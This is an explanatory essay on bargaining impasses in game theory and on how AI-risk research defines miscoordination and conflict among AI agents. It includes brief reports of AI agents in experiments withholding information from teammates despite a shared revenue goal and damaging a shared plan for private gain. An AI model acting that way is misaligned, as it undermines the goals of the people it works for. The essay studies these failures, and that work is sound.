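# When bargainers fail to split a surplus: coordination failure, conflict, or both

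## How a shared surplus is divided and what counts as an impasse

In bargaining, two or more parties decide how to divide something they can obtain only by agreeing. An employer and a union bargain over wages, two states over terms of trade, a buyer and a seller over a price. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described the two-person case as one in which the individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". The difficulty is that they must settle on one of these ways and they rank them differently. If there were only one way to collaborate, both would take it.

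Two agents can share 100 units of money if their demands add up to no more than 100. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's, and both write 60. The demands add up to 120, so neither agent gets anything, although either would have preferred 40 units to nothing.

In economics, the *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs that the parties get if they make no deal, here (0, 0). The *surplus* is the total that the two gain by agreeing. Here it is the full 100 units, but if one agent could get 20 units without a deal, the disagreement point would be (20, 0) and the surplus only 80. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can do better unless another does worse. Here it consists of every division of the full 100 units, such as 50–50, 60–40 or 99–1. Economists call outcomes on the frontier efficient, and (0, 0) is about as inefficient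 as the rules allow.

### The Nash demand game

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, approached bargaining from two directions. One was a set of axioms that a reasonable division should satisfy. The other was a model of the negotiation itself, in which each player chooses separately and for its own benefit. That model, in the version Nash published in 1953, is the source of what economists now call the Nash demand game. For 100 units it runs as follows. Player 1 names a demand x₁ and player 2 a demand x₂, both between 0 and 100 and both at once. The payoffs are

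(x₁, x₂) if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100,

(0, 0) if x₁ + x₂ > 100.

If the demands total less than 100, nobody gets the remainder. The same game played over a single dollar is the textbook exercise "divide the dollar".

The usual tool for predicting bargainers' demands is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, breaks the idea into two components. Each player picks the best action given what it believes the others will do, and those beliefs are correct.

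By this test, the 60–60 clash is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to a demand of 60 is 40. Either agent would have switched to 40 if it had known the other would demand 60. Each may have reasoned soundly from the false belief that the other would ask for 40.

Suppose the demands are 60 and 40. If the player asking for 60 asks for more, the total exceeds 100 and the player gets nothing. If the player asks for less, it gets less. The same is true for the player asking for 40. This reasoning applies to any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, so every such pair is an equilibrium, however lopsided.

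If both players demand 100, both get nothing, and neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because any positive demand still overshoots the total and a demand of zero brings zero. So (100, 100) is also an equilibrium. Anbarci, Rong and Roy call it the "chilling-effect" equilibrium in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. The term comes from labour arbitration, where the prospect of an arbiter who splits the difference makes both sides reluctant to concede anything beforehand.

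There are no other equilibria in which each player names a definite demand. If the demands total less than 100, either player could gain by asking for more. If they total more than 100 and one demand is below 100, the other player could have gotten something by asking for what was left. With demands in whole units, the game has 101 equilibria that use up the money and one that wastes it all. Game theorists call the question of which one the players will settle on the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

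The wasteful equilibrium is fragile, because a player who is sure that the other will demand something, and thinks it might be 90, does better by demanding 10 than by demanding 100. But it shows that an impasse need not involve a mistaken belief, since two players can each predict the other's demand perfectly, make the best possible reply, and still get nothing.

### Two choices instead of a hundred

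Much of the theory uses smaller games in which each player has only two options. In Battle of the Sexes, which Osborne prefers to call Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go to different concerts, both get a payoff of zero. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
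|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to either concert together is an equilibrium. In Osborne's business example, two merging firms have different computer systems. Both gain from using a common system, but each prefers the one it already has. In bargaining terms, the two concerts are two proposed splits, say 60–40 and 40–60, and the parties get nothing unless they name the same one.

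Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the bargaining version, each player makes either a modest demand or a greedy one. Suppose the demands are 40 and 60, and two modest players split what is left over equally.

| | Ask for 40 | Ask for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Ask for 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

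Both games have two pure-strategy equilibria, one favouring each player. In Chicken, the players end with nothing only if both insist, and they do rather well if both give way. In Battle of the Sexes, they also fail if both give way, because each buys a ticket for the other's favourite composer and they sit in different halls. A failure in Battle of the Sexes therefore doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn.

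Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two demands. Connell and Rasmusen work out those odds in *Splitting a Pie*. If the modest demand is a fraction *a* of the whole and the greedy one is 1 − *a*, each player makes the modest demand with probability 2*a*, and bargaining breaks down with probability (1 − 2*a*)². With demands of 40 and 60, bargaining breaks down in 4% of plays and each player averages 48 units. With demands of 10 and 90, it breaks down in 64% of plays and each player averages 18 units. In the second case the players lose most of the money on average, even though both know everything about the game, including the other's odds, and each is replying as well as it can.

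Two other games mark the limits of this family. In a *pure coordination game*, the players' interests do not conflict. For example, two friends who have no preference between two station entrances each get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise, so they can fail only by choosing different entrances. Players with shared interests can also settle on an outcome that is worse for both. In Osborne's two-person Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 2 if both pursue the stag, 1 for going after a hare, and 0 for pursuing the stag alone. Both hunters prefer to catch the stag together, but both chasing hares is also an equilibrium, because neither can catch a stag alone.

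The Prisoner's Dilemma is at the other extreme. Two suspects get 2 each if both keep quiet and 1 each if both inform. If only one informs, that suspect gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each suspect gets more by informing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to inform, and learning the other's choice in advance would not help either of them. A promise to keep quiet would not hold, because each has a reason to break it. By contrast, once two players dividing 100 units expect a 60–40 split, neither gains by departing from it, so even the player who gets 40 and would prefer 60 keeps to it.

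The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of a failed split because its players lack an agreement that would hold up by itself, while the demand game has so many such agreements that the players may fail to settle on one. Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are closer models. Both are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players prefer any deal to none but disagree over which deal to make.

### When no deal is the right result

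*Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) gives the example of a seller who would accept as little as $200 for an item and a buyer who would pay up to $230. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $30 gap, which negotiation researchers call the bargaining zone, is the surplus. If the buyer would pay only $180, no price suits both, so the negotiation should end without a deal, and neither side loses anything by walking away. In its narrow sense, the word *impasse* refers only to talks or demands that end without a deal when some deal would have left both parties better off.

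Schweinsberg and colleagues use "impasse" more broadly, to include negotiations that end because one or both sides prefer no agreement as well as those that end even though an agreement would have benefited both. They asked people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without a deal. Respondents said that both sides had wanted that outcome in 17% of cases, one side in 39%, and neither in 44%. These are one party's recollections, so they are weak evidence of what the other party wanted. But they suggest that in a good share of failed negotiations, at least one side wanted no deal.

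They also argue that a party can prefer to walk away even when the bargaining zone is positive, for instance to show the rest of the market that it is tough. Whether this is an impasse in the narrow sense depends on whether the value of that reputation is counted when calculating the zone. If a reputation for toughness is worth $50 to the seller, then a sale at $230 leaves the seller worse off than no sale, and the zone that looked positive was negative all along. A definition based on whether "some deal would have left both better off" therefore depends on an accurate account of what the parties value.

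An outsider usually doesn't know the bargainers' true limits. Suppose a seller's last price is $240, a buyer's last offer is $190, and they end without a deal. If the seller would have accepted $200 and the buyer would have paid $230, they missed a $30 surplus. If their limits were $235 and $195, they were right to stop. The offers are the same in both cases, and asking the bargainers may not settle it, since each has a motive to hide its limit. Raw failure rates are therefore hard to interpret. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations in which 55% ended without agreement, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of those buyers and sellers could have made a deal.

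*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) estimates how much buyers and sellers valued the cars they bargained over, using about 265,000 sequences, including failed ones, from American wholesale used-car auctions. At these auctions, a dealer whose bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price can then haggle with the seller. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auction bids and put bounds on sellers' values using their responses to the first offer. About 35% of the negotiations failed. In some 17–24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but no sale took place, so roughly half to two-thirds of the failures were impasses in the narrow sense. In the rest, there was nothing to gain from a sale. Although the bargainers were professionals, they lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains to these impasses. These figures are ranges because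 Larsen could only bound the sellers' values, but even the low end is a lot of money in a market with over $80 billion in annual sales.

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both sides' limits and so knows whether a deal was possible. But these negotiations are somewhat artificial. Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that popular negotiation exercises have very wide bargaining zones, of 72% to 100% in the examples they give, against about 5% in car purchases, and that teachers and experimenters tend to nudge participants towards a deal. Divide-the-dollar is the extreme case. Everyone knows that a deal is possible and how much it is worth, so when two players end with nothing, the reason cannot be that no workable deal existed.

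### Offers in turn

In the demand game, neither player can respond to the other. In Osborne's account, choices are "simultaneous" if each player chooses once and for all without knowing what the other has chosen, even if they choose at different times. In most haggling, by contrast, one side makes an offer, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, and delay leaves both worse off.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this process in 1982. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and proposes a split in the next period. The players keep alternating, with no limit on the number of periods, until one accepts. Each period of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, 100 units next period are worth 90 now.

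Nash equilibrium alone does not narrow down the possible outcomes here any more than it does in the demand game. A player who always refuses anything under 70 units can get 70 in equilibrium. But the refusal is an empty threat, because a player offered 65 today would do better to accept it than to wait for 70 tomorrow, which is worth only 63 today. Rubinstein therefore admitted only *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which every player would carry out its plan at every point the game might reach, and this game has exactly one.

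The formula follows in a few lines. Let *v* be the share that a player can secure when it is its turn to propose. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later, and that position is worth δ*v* today. So the current proposer has to offer δ*v*, and has no reason to offer more. It keeps 1 − δ*v*. But what the proposer keeps is *v*, by definition, so *v* = 1 − δ*v*, which gives

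*v* = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 52.6% of the surplus and the other player gets about 47.4%. The split approaches half and half as the players become more patient.

The other prediction is that player 2 accepts the first offer. Both players can work out in advance where haggling would lead, so they agree immediately and waste none of the surplus. Larsen objects that models of this type assume efficiency from the start, since their players know each other's valuations and bargain only when a deal is worth making. Such a model cannot explain a market in which roughly one negotiation in five destroys value. Inefficiency is also possible in this kind of model, even when the players know everything relevant and make no mistakes. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, kept Rubinstein's alternating offers but let the payoffs during each period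 of disagreement depend on a further game between the parties, as when a union decides whether to strike while talks continue. Many equilibria can then return, some of them inefficient.

### Nash's axioms

In his other approach, Nash leaves out the moves and counter-moves and works out what division two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should expect. *The Bargaining Problem* imposes three conditions on the solution. No other feasible outcome may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, the solution must be too. If the parties would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they must still choose it when some of the other bargains become unavailable. Nash also allows each party's payoffs to be rescaled, so the solution does not depend on the units used to measure satisfaction.

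The only rule that meets all these requirements is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If they are dividing 100 units and neither gets anything without a deal, an equal split gives the largest product, 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 2,400. If player 1 could get 20 units without a deal, player 1 gets 60 under the rule and player 2 gets 40, a gain of 40 each. Later theorists have defended rival rules that sometimes give a different split.

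Nash assumed that two rational people would "simply agree" to the solution. He used the demand game to justify that assumption, but the game on its own has many other equilibria. Nash's remedy, as Anbarci and colleagues recount it, was to make the players slightly unsure how much there is to share, so that the chance of a deal falls gradually as their total demands rise past 100. Each player then weighs a slightly larger share against a slightly larger risk of losing all of it. A player asking for 60 has more to lose than one asking for 40, so the first has reason to lower the demand and the second to raise it, and these pressures balance only when the demands are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

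There are respectable arguments for an equal split, and players who had all followed them would have received their money. The two agents who each wrote 60 had 99 whole-number splits available that would have left both better off. They also disagreed about every one of those splits, since each wanted the larger part. Did they fail because they didn't settle on the same one of the many workable agreements, or because each was trying to get more at the other's expense?

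## What miscoordination and conflict mean in work on AI risk

Researchers who study AI risk use the terms *miscoordination* and *conflict* for failures to split a surplus. *Miscoordination* suggests that the agents failed to settle on one of many workable deals, and *conflict* suggests that they fought over shares. But definitions of both terms vary between authors, and the same impasse can get either label.

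*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines miscoordination and conflict as two ways agents can fail to cooperate when we want them to. The failure is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal, and conflict if their goals partly overlap and partly clash. When agents cooperate and we don't want them to, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high, the report calls this collusion.

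Here, two agents have the same goal only if they rank every outcome the same way, as do members of a team that wins or loses a prize together. Two agents competing for one prize have merely symmetric goals, because each wants the prize for itself.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow a rule of moving left, which they attribute to India. Either rule would have worked if both copies had followed it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

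They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars, lawsuits and the overuse of a shared natural resource. They acknowledge that other authors often use the word more narrowly.

Two agents who each demand 60 of 100 units are in conflict, because they have mixed motives and end up off the frontier. Every impasse between bargainers who want different splits is also a conflict, because an impasse by definition means they missed a deal that both would have preferred. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. Two agents who each ask for only 40 units are in conflict because they leave 20 unclaimed, while a bitter haggle that ends at 99–1 is not a conflict because every unit is claimed.

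Under this definition, a failed deal can be labelled before anyone knows why it failed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short summary of the work, instead describes conflict as failure "due to differing goals", which is a claim about causes. Suppose two self-interested agents agree on a 60–40 split, but the second misreads the message and demands 50. The demands total 110, so both get nothing. This is a conflict under the formal definition, although the agents' differing goals did not cause the failure.

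### Where the line blurs

Hammond and colleagues do not always apply the strict condition. They also write that miscoordination can occur when the agents' goals are only approximately the same, or when they share a substantial interest. One possible case they give is two self-driving cars on the same road, whose interests differ a little. Each might get slightly ahead by overtaking, but a collision would harm both far more than overtaking could benefit either.

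They also list multiple equilibria as a possible cause of conflict. A resource can be split in many ways, and the parties may make incompatible demands. This happens in the demand game, and it happened to the two drivers with incompatible rules. Elsewhere they write of avoiding "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", although the strict definition of miscoordination excludes such settings.

Other papers use "miscoordination" even more loosely. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) repeats the shared-goal definition, then applies the word to copyright negotiations in which each creator's agent tries to maximise its own client's revenue. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cites Hammond and colleagues but uses the word for agents with differing goals that get stuck in a stable, inferior pattern of behaviour. *Large language models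 converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses it for the (0, 0) outcome in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which the players prefer different concerts.

### Choices that do not fit together

This usage is also correct under the definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025). Under that definition, players miscoordinate when each uses a strategy that belongs to some efficient equilibrium, but the strategies together are not an equilibrium. If both players demand 60, player 1's demand belongs to the equilibrium 60–40 and player 2's belongs to 40–60, but the two demands together are not an equilibrium. The impasse is therefore miscoordination, even though the players wanted different splits.

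Their main example is a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals, the people they act for. The principals meet only if both assistants name the same slot. Meeting in the first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. The second slot reverses those payoffs, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to each.

Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably send a program that asks for its principal's favourite meeting slot but gives way to any program that always insists. The best reply is to send a program that always insists. Both principals do so, and they never meet because each was wrong about what the other would send. DiGiovanni and colleagues then study programs that can renegotiate after such a clash.

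The two definitions give these labels to four outcomes of the demand game between self-interested players:

| Demands | Payoffs | Hammond and colleagues | DiGiovanni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 0, 0 | conflict | miscoordination |
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | conflict | miscoordination |
| 100 and 100 | 0, 0 | conflict | not miscoordination |
| 99 and 1 | 99, 1 | no failure | no failure |

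Two demands of 100 are not miscoordination under the second definition because they form an equilibrium, though a wasteful one. Some clashes at 60–60 don't count either. If two players of Chicken randomize with the equilibrium probabilities, they will sometimes both demand 60 even though their strategies are in equilibrium. Applying the second definition therefore requires knowing the players' strategies, which can't be determined from their demands alone.

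### The label and the cause

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, define costly conflict as any outcome that is worse for all the agents than some other available outcome. In their account, rational agents could reach such an outcome because they have private information that they have reason to hide, because they can't make binding promises, or because they miscoordinate. Miscoordination is therefore one possible cause of conflict, and the same impasse can be an example of both.

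DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, divide miscoordination into pure coordination failures and bargaining problems. In a pure coordination failure, both agents prefer the same outcome, like two people who want to meet in New York but haven't agreed where, while in a bargaining problem they prefer different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues draw a similar line between miscoordination and conflict, but DiGiovanni and Clifton count both cases as miscoordination.

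Jesse Clifton is an author of all four works. The 2025 taxonomy has 44 authors, who did not all have to endorse every claim in it, but the shared authorship suggests that the difference is mostly one of vocabulary. The choice of definition is a matter of convenience. Sorting failures by the agents' goals is useful for deciding which agents to deploy together, because the goals are often known in advance. Sorting them by whether the strategies fit together is more useful for explaining a failure that has already happened.

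Calling the failure miscoordination, conflict or both does not change what caused it or what would have prevented it. The substantive questions are whether the agents would still have ended with nothing if each had known that the other would demand 60, and whether they would have made compatible demands if neither had cared how the money was split.

A difference in goals can change the way agents fail. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents track what their teammates know, includes cooperative and mixed-motive tasks. In the mixed-motive tasks, some agents damaged the shared plan for private gain, and others revealed their private aims so early that their partners could block them. Still, one model did better on the hard mixed-motive tasks than on the hard cooperative ones.

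### Three test cases

Suppose two copies of one model bargain over 100 units, and each is told to maximise its own share. Their goals are symmetric but not identical, because "my share" refers to a different share for each copy. So if both demand 60, they are in conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition. They have miscoordinated by DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition.

Their similarity might still have prevented this. Hammond and colleagues describe a line of reasoning, defended by some decision theorists, in which an agent facing a near-copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. A copy that reasoned this way would expect a demand of 51 to meet the same demand, so it would ask for 50. Both copies would get half, although their goals would be as opposed as before. This works because the demand game has an equal split. It fails in Battle of the Sexes, where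 two copies get nothing if both insist on their own favourite concert or if both give way.

Now suppose one company owns both accounts, and its two agents care only about whether the money comes in. One asks for 70, expecting the other to ask for 30, but the other asks for 50. This is miscoordination under either definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the word for this kind of failure, as when one of an organisation's agents misunderstands work handed to it by another. A single message would have prevented it. As Hammond and colleagues point out, when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. However, two selfish agents could also have made demands of 70 and 50.

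In the last case, two self-interested agents differ over one unit in a hundred. Each can ask for 49.5 or 50.5, and if both ask for 50.5, they get nothing. Strictly, this is a conflict, because their interests are not identical. But they have at least as much in common as the two self-driving cars, so the case could count as miscoordination under Hammond and colleagues' looser wording. Hammond and colleagues give no threshold between the two.

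The incentive to insist has no such threshold either. In the Chicken version of the game, an agent gains on average by demanding 50.5 only if it is more than 99% sure that the other will give way. With demands of 40 and 60, it must be more than 80% sure, and with demands of 10 and 90, only more than 20%. So if two agents lose everything over a single unit, a mistaken expectation or a slip is a more likely explanation than greed. With demands of 10 and 90, a clash can easily happen because both agents took a sensible gamble. Both clashes count as conflict under the strict definition, but DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition can classify both as miscoordination.

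### Whether greater capability would help

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination between agents with a shared goal to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though it may still be a risk in the near term. They do not expect the same of conflict, which they think could get worse because more capable agents may be better at pursuing aims that clash.

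Hammond and colleagues argue that a bargainer who is unsure about the other side has to weigh a better deal against the risk of refusal. Suppose a demand of 50 is certain to succeed and a demand of 60 has a 90% chance. The larger demand yields 54 on average, so a self-interested agent that calculates correctly will ask for 60 and get nothing one time in ten. Better arithmetic would not change its choice, and Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI "may not solve such problems by default". Clifton and colleagues make the related point that even agents that could prove their intentions to each other would sometimes have to commit before they knew what the other had committed to.

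So far, the evidence for this prediction is mixed for agents with a shared goal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simulated workplace where each needed information that others held. Sending information carried no penalty, and all the copies had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple scripted strategy, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. General capability did not predict success across eight models, but eight are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, and all date from 2025.

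The experiment also shows that a shared instruction does not guarantee a shared goal. When the software answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95% of the scripted score. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The copies of o3 could do the work but withheld information from one another. If they were in effect pursuing something other than the group's revenue, the forecast about agents with the same goal does not apply to them.

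Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of pure coordination in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models questions with several possible answers, where success meant choosing the same answer as others without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but they did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture. The researchers varied reasoning effort in two models, and more reasoning did not help either one and sometimes hurt. One of the two often produced a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly shuffled list. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoning will fix miscoordination, although thinking for longer is not the same as being more capable.

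Neither result tests the forecast about bargaining. A test would need to compare weaker and stronger models that bargain for their own gain over a surplus of known size. If impasses became rare as the models improved, while their goals and the rules stayed the same, that would be evidence against the forecast.

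## The argument that an impasse is a coordination failure

When two agents each demand 60 of 100 units and get nothing, the argument for calling their impasse a coordination failure runs as follows:

1. Both agents prefer any deal that benefits them to no deal.
2. Every split of the full surplus is a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that expects a given split has no reason to depart from it.
3. At 60 against 60, each agent would have gained 40 units by demanding 40, so each regrets its own demand.
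4. If agents who all wanted a deal regret their own choices on learning what the others chose, their expectations did not match.
5. So the impasse is a coordination failure.

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* similarly describes bargaining as a game with several equilibria in which the parties prefer different agreements but share an interest in avoiding disagreement.

An agent regrets a choice, in the sense used here, if it wishes that it alone had chosen differently. The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Convention* (1969) that in an equilibrium no one regrets a choice after learning how the others chose, and no one has "lost through lack of foreknowledge". Two suspects who both inform in the Prisoner's Dilemma may wish that both had kept quiet, but neither wishes to have been the only one who did. At 60–60, each agent does regret its choice.

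Regret would not make an impasse a coordination failure if the bargainers did not also both want a deal. Two players who tie at rock-paper-scissors both regret their choices, since each could have won, but they had nothing to coordinate on because no other outcome would have been better for both.

### From tactics to focal points

The idea that expectations decide a bargain owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he considered what he called pure bargaining, in which each party is guided mainly by what it expects the other to accept. One side concedes because it thinks the other won't. The other holds out because it expects the first to concede, based on what it thinks the first believes, and so on. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $230, a seller would take $200, and each knows this. Whatever price they consider, at least one of them would have accepted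 a worse one rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Schelling concluded that there is "no resting place". In that essay he sought to explain the outcome by tactics, chiefly ways for one side to bind itself to a demand.

In his later book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling gives another answer. Two people who lose each other in a department store without a plan for meeting can often find each other by going somewhere obvious. Guessing where the other would go if left alone doesn't help, because the other is guessing too. They need a place that each can expect the other to expect, which Schelling called a *focal point*. An outcome may stand out because of precedent, symmetry or accident. Being unique helps a great deal, so the lost-and-found is a poor meeting place if the store has several.

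Schelling then gave the players opposing interests. Two parachutists land in the same area with identical maps and no way to communicate, and both dislike walking. If the map shows one obvious meeting place, they both go there, and whoever landed nearer gets the better bargain by walking less. The other might prefer a fairer division of the walk but cannot propose one.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on small groups of people. Under the rules of the demand game, 36 out of 40 claimed exactly half of $100. He also presented the game as a tax. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 between them. Each writes down a contribution, and if the contributions total less than $25, each must pay the full $25. This is logically equivalent to a demand game over a $25 refund, yet 12 of 16 respondents divided the tax into $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family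 sizes and spending habits to the question, most people chose an equal split.

The two sides had the same opposed interests in each version of Schelling's tax question, so that opposition alone can't explain why the split changed. A change in what people expected of each other can explain it, but changing the incomes may also have changed what respondents thought was fair, and the questionnaires can't separate the two explanations. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and controlled experiments came later.

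Another of his puzzles shows what happens to people who miss the focal point. Two commanders each had to send their troops to a line on a map, and they would fight unless they chose the same line. Most respondents chose the river. Among those who chose another line, 55 of the 56 possible pairings would have led to a fight.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when the parties can talk. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold there because 50% is an obvious place to stop, whereas retreating to 49% invites the other side to expect further retreat. If so, talks are most likely to fail when no division stands out, or when a different division stands out to each side.

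### How much common interest coordination requires

Schelling introduced the term "mixed-motive game" for bargaining and reserved "coordination game" for players whose interests coincide perfectly. Lewis, who built on this work, defined coordination problems less strictly, as situations with at least two coordination equilibria in which common interest predominates.

A *coordination equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no one would have been better off if any one agent alone, themselves or another, had acted differently. The 60–40 split in the demand game qualifies. If the agent asking for 60 had asked for more, both would have received nothing, and if it had asked for less, the other would still have received 40. The same reasoning applies to the agent asking for 40.

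In the version of Chicken where two modest players share what is left over, the 60–40 split does not meet Lewis's definition. The agent with 40 would have had 50 if the other agent alone had asked for 40 instead of 60. Lewis excludes a similar case from his account of convention, in which everyone at a party dresses alike but some guests wish a few people had worn the wrong clothes, so they could sneer at them. So whether his definition covers a bargaining game can depend on a detail such as what happens to unclaimed money.

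Predominance is a matter of degree. Lewis compares how much the agents' payoffs differ within an outcome with how much payoffs differ between outcomes. In one of his examples, two people want to meet but prefer different places. The largest difference is 0.5 within an outcome and 1.5 between outcomes, a ratio of one to three. For two agents who can demand only 40 or 60, the differences are 20 and 60, the same ratio. If they can demand only 10 or 90, the differences are 80 and 90, and if they can demand anything up to 100, both are 100. Lewis gives no cut-off, but his definition fits a dispute over 40 and 60 much better than one in which an agent can demand nearly everything.

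Other philosophers have dropped the requirement that common interest predominate. Vanderschraaf and Richards, in *Joint beliefs in conflictual coordination games* (1997), treat crisis bargaining and the provision of public goods as coordination games that involve conflict. Vanderschraaf has also proposed a broader account of convention than Lewis's. It requires that each agent have a decisive reason to keep to an arrangement if they expect the others to, and that some agents would have had a decisive reason to act differently if their expectations had been different. A 60–40 split meets both conditions, even if the agent who gets 40 dislikes it. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, also argues against critics of Lewis that conventions can emerge where interests conflict.

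Vanderschraaf (2018), in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, modelled agents who bargain repeatedly and learn from experience what to expect. The agents could settle into various conventions for dividing the same good. Their interests remained as opposed as before, so they had acquired only matching expectations. The agents were simulated and followed a simple learning rule, and the result shows only that opposed interests need not prevent a stable agreement.

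### How rational agents come to clash

In *On the Principle of Coordination*, Janssen finds it more puzzling that people coordinate than that intelligent agents miss a deal that would benefit everyone. When a game has several strict equilibria, standard game theory cannot explain why people tend to choose actions that belong to the same one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues model the failure using *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player assigns probabilities to what the other might do and chooses whatever maximises its own expected payoff given those beliefs. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the beliefs can be wrong.

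In the meeting example, called the Scheduling Game, both principals sent an insistent program because each expected the other to send a flexible one that would give way. This expectation was reasonable because a flexible program takes advantage of opponents that yield and avoids a clash with those that never do.

A principal gets 3 from its own favourite slot and 1 from the other's. If it thinks its opponent will be flexible with probability *p* and insistent otherwise, insisting is worth 3*p* on average, while accepting the other's favourite slot is worth 1 for certain. Insisting is therefore better whenever *p* is above one third. If two principals each put *p* at one half, each expects 1.5 from insisting, so both insist and get 0.

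The same reasoning applies to agents who can demand only 40 or 60. Demanding 60 is worth more on average than a certain 40 if the chance that the other agent will demand 40 is above two thirds. Two agents who each put that chance at 70% will both demand 60. Their calculations are correct, but their beliefs about each other are too optimistic.

### Clashes without mistaken beliefs

Two agents can also clash when both have accurate beliefs, if each chooses at random. Suppose again that they can demand only 40 or 60 and that unclaimed money is lost. A demand of 40 always succeeds. If the other agent asks for 40 with probability *p*, a demand of 60 brings 60*p* on average. An agent is willing to randomize only if the two demands are worth the same:

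60*p* = 40, so *p* = 2/3.

In this equilibrium, each agent demands 60 one time in three, and both do so one time in nine. Each averages 40 units, so together they lose 20 of the 100 available. About 11 are lost to impasses and about 9 to plays in which both ask for 40, leaving 20 unclaimed. In the Chicken version, the impasse rate was 4%, because two players who asked for 40 shared the remainder and so had less reason to risk demanding 60.

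One of Schelling's puzzles is a Battle of the Sexes with prizes of $3 and $2, which the players win only by making the same call in heads or tails. Matching on heads gives A the larger prize, and matching on tails gives it to B. In the mixed equilibrium, B chooses heads with a probability *q* that leaves A indifferent:

3*q* = 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.4.

By the same calculation, A chooses heads with probability 0.6. Their choices match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so they mismatch 52% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of $1.20. That is less than the $2 each would get from their less preferred agreement, and slightly less than the $1.25 they would average by tossing separate coins.

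Schelling's respondents did better than that. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's chose heads. If we pair them at random, they match about 58% of the time, and the A's average $1.66 and the B's $1.25. So the habit of putting heads before tails helped the A's, and the B's did about as well as they would have if both sides had flipped coins.

These equilibria cast doubt on the claim that regret is a sign of mismatched expectations. After a clash, both players regret their choices, but neither had a false belief, since each knew the other's odds exactly. One could still blame the clash on the lack of a common signal. If both could see the same coin and each called whatever it showed, they would never mismatch and would average $2.50 each, even though their interests would be as opposed as before. The clash therefore still looks like a coordination failure, though "mismatched expectations"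 describes it only loosely.

### Objections to the premises

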